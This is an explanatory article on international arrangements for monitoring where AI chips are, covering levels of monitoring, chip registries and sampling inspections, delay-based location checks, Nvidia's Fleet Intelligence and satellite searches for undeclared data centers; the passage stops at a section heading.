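# International arrangements for monitoring where AI chips are, from national self-monitoring to universal inspection

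## What an agreement on chip locations has to settle

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers connect thousands of them into clusters housed in data centers. International monitoring of chip locations means any arrangement in which governments learn how many AI chips a country has and at which sites, and someone checks that this information is true. No single agreement does this worldwide, but there are national reporting rules, conditions that the United States attaches to its exports, and several draft treaties.

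Much of the current interest comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Other people want to know where the chips are so that they can limit AI development, or keep that option open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could be confident that nobody was secretly building a dangerous AI system if they knew where nearly all AI chips were and could verify that those chips were busy with something else. Verification here means the ways one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by being able to detect violations.

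### Counting chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website uses 16-bit operations instead and sets one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP per second.

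A treaty would have to set one rule on number format and keep to it. A chip can perform well in one format and poorly in another, so the rule affects how much its owner has to declare. Epoch AI warns that a single specification doesn't capture chips' different strengths.

The world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

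### Why chips and not algorithms or data

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue on four grounds that computing power is the easiest of these to govern.

Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of visible equipment. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another. An algorithm has neither property. Once somebody publishes it, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also easy to count and their speed is a known specification, whereas nobody has a good measure of research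 talent.

The last reason is that very few firms can make AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. High-end AI chips for data centers also made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so a monitoring scheme can leave out phones, cars and laptops.

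All this applies to big clusters of specialized chips, but less well each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold annually. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. If a treaty's limits stay fixed while training requires fewer chips, its inspectors will end up monitoring the wrong sites.

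### What the parties have to agree on

An agreement has to define which chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria of US export controls, which consider total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. The United States has already had to revise those criteria once because it is hard to specify which chips should count. Most proposals exclude consumer graphics cards. If someone learned to pool gaming cards for a serious training run, monitors would have to either ignore those cards or track them in people's homes.

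An agreement has to set the cluster size above which its rules apply. Past and proposed thresholds range from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The low figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would ban any larger concentration outside monitored facilities. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 implied roughly the high figure. It required operators to report clusters with fast networking and more than 10^20 operations per second, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would require licenses from 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second, about 100 or 1,000 H100s.

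The limit determines how quickly someone who stays under it could complete a forbidden training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed would need two years to do that much computation, while ten thousand would need a little over a day. (Real runs get perhaps half the rated speed, which doubles both times.) A low limit therefore slows forbidden runs far more, but it also creates many more sites to watch, and smaller sites are harder to find if nobody declares them.

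An agreement has to settle who declares where chips are. It could be the chip's owner, the data center's operator, the manufacturer, or the state on behalf of all of them. These are often different parties, since a data center developer or outside investors may own part of a cluster that a technology company runs. Ansari's survey of rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain finds that they all rely on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

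An agreement has to settle who inspects the chips, if anyone does. It could be a domestic regulator, the country that sold the chips, officials from a rival country, or staff of an international body. This choice also determines how much technology the arrangement needs. Chips that report their own location would spare the host country some visits, but Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with enough physical access can do without most of the technology that is not yet finished.

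**Who sees the results?** A full list of a country's clusters is valuable to its competitors and to anyone planning an attack. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Negotiators could restrict the list to a few officials, or have inspectors report only whether a declaration was correct, though the parties would then have to trust the inspectors.

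An agreement also has to settle what happens after a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but not consequences. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt the offending project. An agreement that specifies no consequences may still help build confidence, but a state that plans to cheat will notice that there are none.

### Five levels of monitoring

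The answers to these questions tend to come in bundles. The table sorts the bundles into five levels.

| Level | Who declares, and to whom | Who may check | Coverage: whose chips | Access: how closely outsiders may look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-only monitoring | Owners or operators, to their own government | That government alone | One country's | No right to look; only satellites and other intelligence |
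| Supplier-led monitoring | Buyers abroad, to the supplier state or its chip companies | The supplier state, which accepts no checks in return | Exported chips, in however many countries buy them | As far as the terms of sale allow |
| Bloc monitoring | Members, to each other or to a shared office | Members or shared inspectors, under common rules | The members' | As far as members trust one another |
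| Reciprocal inspection | Each of two rival states, to the other | Each rival, on the other's territory | The two rivals' | As close as the two can bear |
| Universal inspection | All states or nearly all, to a common body | Inspectors from that body | Nearly every large cluster | Close; in some drafts inspectors stay on site |

This scale orders proposals and current practice, and no law defines it. Other authors divide the field differently. Ansari, for example, separates domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and self-regulation by industry. The levels also differ greatly in how far they have been put into practice. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a step toward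 national-only monitoring. Supplier-led monitoring is under way, while reciprocal and universal inspection have only been proposed.

The scale combines two variables, coverage (whose chips the arrangement includes) and access (how closely outsiders may examine them). These can vary independently. A worldwide registry without inspectors would include every country's chips, but no one could test the lists that countries filed. A pact between two states could let each side's inspectors open server racks in the other's data centers while the rest of the world went unmonitored. Coverage also does not rise steadily from row to row, since a dominant supplier may reach into more countries than any alliance has members. A real treaty may also fit two rows at once. The draft by Scher and colleagues aims at global participation, yet it puts the United States and China in charge and supports each of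 them in verifying the other independently.

### Three jobs for any monitoring system

The levels describe who may inspect the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work to be done into three jobs, which they derive from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control.

- Keep monitored chips from misuse. This succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
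- Bring new chips under monitoring. This succeeds if every new chip that matters goes from the factory into a monitored facility.
- Find hidden capacity, meaning chips that exist but that nobody has declared or monitors. This succeeds if no facility above the agreed size remains unknown.

The jobs are not equally hard. If inspectors lose confidence in a monitored facility, they can have its power cut. If chips are diverted between factory and data center, governments can halt production, because there are so few factories. There is no comparable fallback for hidden capacity, because nobody can switch off a building they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first job to fail as the relevant cluster size shrinks. The search becomes easier once every new chip goes into a monitored facility, because it then only has to cover chips that were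 already in circulation when the agreement began.

Most of the eight proposals compared here focus more on monitoring known chips than on the other two jobs. This is understandable, since the interesting engineering problems involve known chips, but it means the weakest point gets the least attention.

They acknowledge that their analysis assumes governments do these jobs properly and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's work. The levels of access matter because a government could do all three jobs perfectly at home and a suspicious rival would still not know.

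### Location, user and use

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Most AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI owned very little of that hardware. A registry of sites and owners would list most of those chips under the cloud companies that rent them out.

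Location checks also miss remote use across borders. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them in Southeast Asia, and even a perfect location check would find nothing wrong, because the chips never leave the country where they are supposed to be. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*.

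US regulators have begun to write rules about users for this reason. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made it a license condition for chips going to China that the recipient screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department required a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that will give companies based in China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia now makes specialized cloud providers run software that verifies the identity and location of their chips for US audits, as eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes. The software establishes where the chips are, but people still have to check ownership records to find out whether a customer with a Singaporean name is really a Chinese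 company.

Monitoring how chips are used is harder still. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving its products. An inspector could not have learned this split by counting the chips.

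## How declared chips are counted and located

Checking a country's declared AI chips is like auditing a warehouse. The owner provides a list, an auditor picks items from it and checks that they are on the shelves, and someone then has to make sure nothing leaves before the next visit. In a newer approach, chips could confirm their own location over the internet, but this depends on keeping a secret inside every chip.

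### Why monitors follow chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer to start from the chips rather than from data centers, even though data centers are large and don't move. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction of them house AI chips, so inspectors with a complete list would spend most of their time at the wrong ones. Developers could also split a training run across several modest data centers instead of using one huge one. New AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. If monitors record each chip when it leaves the plant and every time it moves, the kind of building it ends up in matters much less.

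Once monitors lose track of a chip, it is hard to find again, because from a distance it looks like any other computer and it has no distinctive physical properties. Scher and Thiergart therefore put little weight on searching for secret data centers, though they allow that searching may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. Their argument is weaker for the millions of chips already in use, because nobody kept records of those from the factory onward.

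### The first declaration and the registry

The procedure begins with a baseline declaration, in which each country states which sites hold AI chips on an agreed date, how many, and of what model. Countries need a common date because chips change hands all the time, and two lists drawn up a month apart could count the same shipment twice or miss it. The first baseline will contain mistakes even if everyone is honest. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of chips, only public estimates that are often very uncertain. They expect new laws and the small number of chip producers to help governments locate a significant fraction of existing chips. A producer's sales records are a useful cross-check. If they show 500,000 chips going to a country that declares 450,000, someone has to account for the difference.

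If a host declares only a total, it could show inspectors the same thousand chips at two sites, so each chip needs an identifier. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what the company's monitoring software reads from customers' machines, includes a serial number and a second unique code, called a UUID, for each chip. These identifiers are enough if the host is honest. If it isn't, inspectors can't rely on a printed label, which anyone can copy, or on a number read by software unless they trust the computer that reports it. A cryptographic key locked inside the chip is much harder to copy.

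US prosecutors allege that one smuggling group used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), though nobody has proved this in court. Counting boxes alone would not expose such replicas, but having the machines switched on and comparing their identifiers with the list might.

The identifiers go into a chip registry, a list of individual chips with the owner and location of each. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, operators register their chips with a central regulator, and each transfer requires an update naming the new owner. They rate its feasibility as high and think a government could have one in less than a year. The difficult part is catching every transfer. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Jacob Feldgoise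 of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, and each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. The registry also needs to require some proof that broken chips were destroyed, because otherwise the easiest way to remove a working chip from it would be to report the chip as scrap.

### How many chips to check

Nobody can examine millions of chips one by one, so inspectors would look for a random sample of those on the list. Suppose a share *f* of the declared chips is missing. A chip picked at random is in its place with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* such picks all turn out to be in place is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

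1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the declared chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find no missing chips is (0.99)^300, or about 0.05, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the missing share.

| Share of chips missing | Chips missing from a stock of one million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
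|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | about 60 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 |

The formula does not include the size of the stock, so 300 checks work as well for five million chips as for fifty thousand if the same share is missing. (In a small stock they work slightly better than the formula predicts, because inspectors don't pick the same chip twice.) But an agreement is usually concerned with the number of missing chips, and the same number is a smaller share of a larger stock. Ten thousand missing chips are 1% of a stock of one million and 0.1% of a stock of ten million, so the country with more chips needs ten times as many checks. At the very low limits that some drafts propose, inspectors would have to check a large share of the stock. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 chips are missing, they would have to check about one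 chip in six, however large the stock.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors themselves choose which chips to check, from a list the host can no longer change, and that the host has no time to replace missing chips. If the host can truck chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors, the inspectors may count the same chips twice. Visiting several sites on the same day and matching chip identifiers both help prevent this.

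Many servers hold eight chips each, so inspectors who open 38 servers can check 304 chips. But if a cheater removed whole servers, this amounts to only 38 independent checks. With 1% of chips missing, the chance of finding a gap is then about 32%, rather than the 95% that 304 independent checks would give. The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognizes a missing chip. If replicas fool the inspector half the time, the number of checks has to double.

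Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as being away for repair. If half a percent of an honest country's chips were away at any time, an inspection that checked 300 chips would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one missing. A single missing chip should therefore lead to a request for the repair papers. Inspectors would have to agree beforehand on how many unexplained absences they will tolerate, and a cheating country could try to stay under that number.

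Sampling from a list of declared chips cannot find chips that were never on it. A country that truthfully declares 900,000 chips and keeps another 100,000 in an undeclared building will pass every such check, because none of the declared chips are missing. Inspectors can partly make up for this by also picking machines on the floor of declared buildings and looking them up in the registry. This can find undeclared chips in those buildings, but finding chips anywhere else requires other methods.

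### Seals, cameras and repeat visits

A count is accurate only for the day of the visit. If 1% of the chips are missing and stay missing, one visit with 100 checks has a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and three such visits have the same 95% chance as one visit with 300 checks. Spreading the checks over several visits also gives inspectors a chance to detect chips that disappear later in the year.

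Periodic inspection does little against a cheat who borrows chips and returns them between visits. Ten thousand borrowed H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in two or three days, so they could leave after one monthly inspection and be back well before the next. Where routine visits are too infrequent to catch this, Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras trained on the chips and perimeter controls, citing nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such shared monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their report also proposes that inspectors check the chips for tampering and audit each site's security.

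Seals are a cheaper supplement. A tamper-evident seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a rack or removed a chip, though it doesn't prevent either. Scher and Thiergart note that such measures only help if enforcement follows. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the right standard for monitoring hardware in general, and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states declare about their nuclear material. The standard is sensible for chips because a wealthy state can probably defeat any lock if it has the chip on a bench for long enough, but would find it much harder to defeat thousands of seals without leaving a trace.

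### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A location attestation is a signed message from a chip, or from hardware beside it, that lets someone far away estimate where the chip is. GPS is poorly suited to this because, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and people can fake them.

Most current proposals instead time a chip's reply to a server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found such delay-based schemes the most promising. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a report in IEEE Spectrum, compares the general idea to Apple's Find My feature, though phones use a different method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret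 key and returns. The server checks the signature to establish which chip replied, then looks at how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone out and come back in that time, so the chip can be at most

200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometers

away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. With a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is some 2,500 kilometers away and could not answer over fiber in less than 25.

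The result is an upper limit on distance. Cables take detours, other traffic holds the signal up, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. All of this makes the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add more delay on purpose but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a busy network. (A cautious verifier would calculate with 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links are faster than ordinary fiber. The 10-millisecond limit then grows to 1,500 kilometers.)

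Accuracy depends largely on where the landmarks are. The reply time to each landmark puts the chip within a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, suggests a way to correct for traffic. At the moment of the check, the verifier measures the ordinary delay to a known machine at the site where the chip should be and compares it with the delay of the chip's signed reply. Signing very likely adds less than a millisecond, so a larger difference would be suspicious. It is harder to show which country a chip is in near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, and a server there would need to receive replies in under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border. In most places, this method is accurate enough for a treaty that only requires knowing which country a chip is in, but verifying which building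 it is in requires inspectors.

### The secret key

The timing shows that something near the landmark replied. Only the signature identifies the chip, and anyone who has the chip's secret key can produce that signature. If an owner extracts the key and puts it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can keep replying after the chip has been moved elsewhere, and its response times will still match those of a chip in Malaysia.

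Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue. Some existing chips, including the H100, contain such a key, but it is unclear how well it is protected. They think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They have in mind a government that holds the chips in its own buildings and is willing to spend billions of dollars to get around the agreement. A rival would also have to trust that the design contains no hidden way to extract the keys, which is difficult when the designer is an American company and the host is China, or the other way round.

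In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose to avoid this problem by recognizing each chip from a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored secret. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Monitoring a national stock would be much harder, because the method would have to tell hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips apart.

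Another way is to put the secret key in separate hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor mounted beside the AI chip, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. If someone tries to get at the key, the AI chip might destroy itself. The secure processor can be far simpler than an AI chip, which makes it easier to protect and quicker to produce. Technicians could fit it to chips already in use, but they would first have to find those chips and get temporary access to them.

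### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. A chip in a crate, on a ship, or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet can't respond, and neither can a stolen chip that its new owner has unplugged from the network. The verifier can't tell these cases apart remotely.

An agreement therefore needs a rule for chips that do not respond. It could, for example, require every chip to respond once a week and treat any chip that fails to do so as unaccounted for until someone explains why. Stored chips could go into sealed crates that inspectors check periodically, and inspectors would need to visit sites that stay offline for security reasons. A long interval between responses gives a violator time to use a chip elsewhere and return it, but with a short one, inspectors will spend much of their time investigating missed responses caused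 by power cuts and routine maintenance.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, so its own monitoring tool is the obvious candidate for a large-scale system. Nvidia (2026) introduced Fleet Intelligence in May as a free service that helps data center operators monitor their chips. Specialized cloud providers abroad must now run this software for US audits.

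The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, how hot they run and what errors occur, and sends these readings (telemetry) to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the agent cannot change the server's configuration.

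On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs a cryptographic check, called attestation, daily or on demand. The chip measures the state of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values that untampered firmware should produce and returns a pass or a fail. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service collects telemetry but does not run attestation.

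A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not of where the chip is. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, new machines appear in the inventory as "Unassigned", and the operator then sorts them into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. The dashboard therefore shows the location the operator entered.

The agent reports each machine's public internet address, but this is weak evidence of the machine's location. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips on China Telecom's network through another Nvidia monitoring tool, which operators sometimes leave open to the internet. Lava could not determine where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

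Nvidia has also worked on software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to an Nvidia official cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company's technical pages on its Fleet Intelligence tool describe no such check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how audits would verify location when it made the tool compulsory for foreign cloud firms.

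For now, Fleet Intelligence is mainly an inventory system with a good test of authenticity. The operator controls the server on which the agent runs, so anyone relying on the unsigned readings has to trust the operator. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 of its chips, which is less than one percent of the tens of millions that a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware are in service in approved countries.

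### Inspection and attestation compared

The CSET researchers whom Tavenner interviewed compared ways of checking where exported chips are, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and ping-based checks (their name for timed replies) met all four criteria. Five methods fell short on security: mailing chips in for inspection, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, using GPS, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia's documents describe it, most resembles the inventory software.

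Ping-based checks are cheaper than physical inspections. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This is expected, since an inspector needs a plane ticket and a working day for every site, while a landmark server can ping another thousand chips at almost no extra cost. However, the simulations concern smuggled exports and count only diverted chips. A treaty inspector also looks for broken seals and gets some idea of whether the site matches its description. Pings can't do either, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage when monitoring is meant to do more than catch smugglers.

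It is hard to say whether inspections or remote location checks are more intrusive. An inspector may learn about a building's layout, security and customers. A bare ping reveals only a chip's rough region, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act (a US bill that would require location verification), points out that operators already collect far more revealing data about their chips. But a tool like Fleet Intelligence sends much more than a ping, and readings of power use could reveal when a company is training a model. Not every host trusts that the checks will be limited to location. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as back doors for the United States, which Nvidia denies. An inspector's access, by contrast, ends with the visit. Rivals would still have to negotiate whether to admit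 each other's inspectors.

Experts seem to disagree about how ready these checks are. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspections could begin immediately, but that secure location checks on the chip itself were at least two years away. They thought the separate secure processor might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. The CSET researchers, writing two years later, consider ping-based checks good enough to use now. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise gives policymakers a choice of checks that they could put in place in about a year.

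Much of the disagreement arises because the sources consider different kinds of cheaters. CSET and Avellar write about export controls, where the typical opponent is a profit-seeking smuggling ring and a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart write about treaties, where the opponent may be a government with its own chip laboratories. A method that is ready for use against smugglers can be years away from being ready for use against such a government. MIRI still held in 2026 that current chip security could not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. CSET's favorable verdict therefore does not extend to a treaty between great powers.

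Both methods are open to tampering. To deceive inspectors, a host has to build replicas or move hardware around at every site they might visit, and the people involved may reveal the deception. But a flaw in a chip's design is present in every chip of that model. A state that learned to extract keys cheaply could use them to answer location checks from the declared sites while thousands of chips ran elsewhere, and the landmark servers would record nothing unusual.

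The CSET researchers would use inspections to supplement ping-based checks, especially to follow up on suspicious results. That is probably the right approach against smugglers. In a treaty between states, inspectors should also visit a random sample of chips whose replies look perfect, because a stolen key would produce such replies.

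## How undeclared chips are looked for

Monitors have to look for undeclared chips without the owner's help, and they can start in two ways. They can subtract the chips they can account for from the number manufacturers have sold, which shows how many are missing but not where they are. They can also look for the buildings that house the chips, since a large cluster uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. That search also turns up many buildings that have nothing to do with AI, so monitors need both methods.

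The sources of evidence differ a good deal in the access they need.

| Source of evidence | Access it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Large cooling equipment, substations, construction work |
| Aircraft | Permission to fly over the area | The same things in finer detail |
| Electricity records | Cooperation from the power company | Large loads that stay level day and night |
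| Sales and ownership records | Public filings, and cooperation from manufacturers and resellers | How many chips nobody can account for |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | People who know about a site and can talk safely | Sites of any size |
| Challenge inspections | A right of entry under the agreement | What is inside a building |

A state can use satellites and its other intelligence tools, which arms control treaties call national technical means, to look for undeclared chips even in a rival country that refuses all cooperation. Most other methods depend on people inside the country or on rights that a treaty would have to grant.

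### Counting what is missing

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

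These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that about 16 million of those were running by then, assuming chips start running three months after they are sold. The other four million were presumably in transit, in storage or in unfinished buildings. That is four times the million left over in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, so a first declaration that listed only working clusters would leave out a very large number of chips.

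The ceiling also assumes that a chip with a known owner isn't hidden, but Epoch AI has located the buildings for only about 15% of the same 20.2 million. If a government ran the secret project, it could take chips from a company whose purchases are fully on record. The ceiling is therefore more useful against smugglers and rogue companies than against a state that cheats with its own industry's help.

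The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing. It estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the group's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Most chips are in enormous data centers, and the group would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If 1.5% of today's 20 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, those 300,000 would still be enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before any allowance for detection.

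A data center also needs specialized networking, power and cooling equipment, and buying it leaves records, as buying chips does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the suppliers of this equipment among the possible sources of information. To find smuggled chips, Scher and colleagues want authorities to watch the repair trade as well as smuggling networks. Watching repairs is sensible because chips in a secret cluster also break down, and their owner can't send them back to Nvidia.

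### What a satellite can see

The best clue from above is the cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten work out how it changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they tend to stand beside very big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small with a row of tall cooling towers looks odd enough for an analyst to pick out.

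At 1,000 H100-equivalents, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a site, because the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The main test of this is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to distinguish pictures of data centers from pictures of other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

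The 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that they don't publish. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well under 10. A perfect record on real data centers also doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to investigate 10,000 innocent buildings to find perhaps one or two secret data centers.

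The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less hopeful about searching. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, studied two very large sites whose locations were already public. Satellite images showed that an official statement about one of them, the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, was wrong. Its builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

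The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the study identified the substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's method, which estimates a site's power from the number and type of its cooling units, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300. That range is precise enough to distinguish a huge cluster from a large one, but not for an inspector to detect that a tenth of the chips were missing.

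The study's images did not show chips, racks or indoor cooling equipment, though pictures taken before a building has a roof may show how many rows of racks are planned. The study also found this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known, because even the largest may look too generic to recognize. This seems to contradict Clymer's result, but his program only had to recognize the data centers in a sample of images, while a monitor has to search a whole country where nearly every building is something else.

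Epoch AI's own practice supports the more cautious view. Its researchers start with news, permits and company documents, then use satellite images to confirm what they have read. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they told readers that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size. For now, satellite images can probably confirm a suspected site as small as 10 megawatts, but finding one that size without a lead is harder.

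### Aircraft and electricity records

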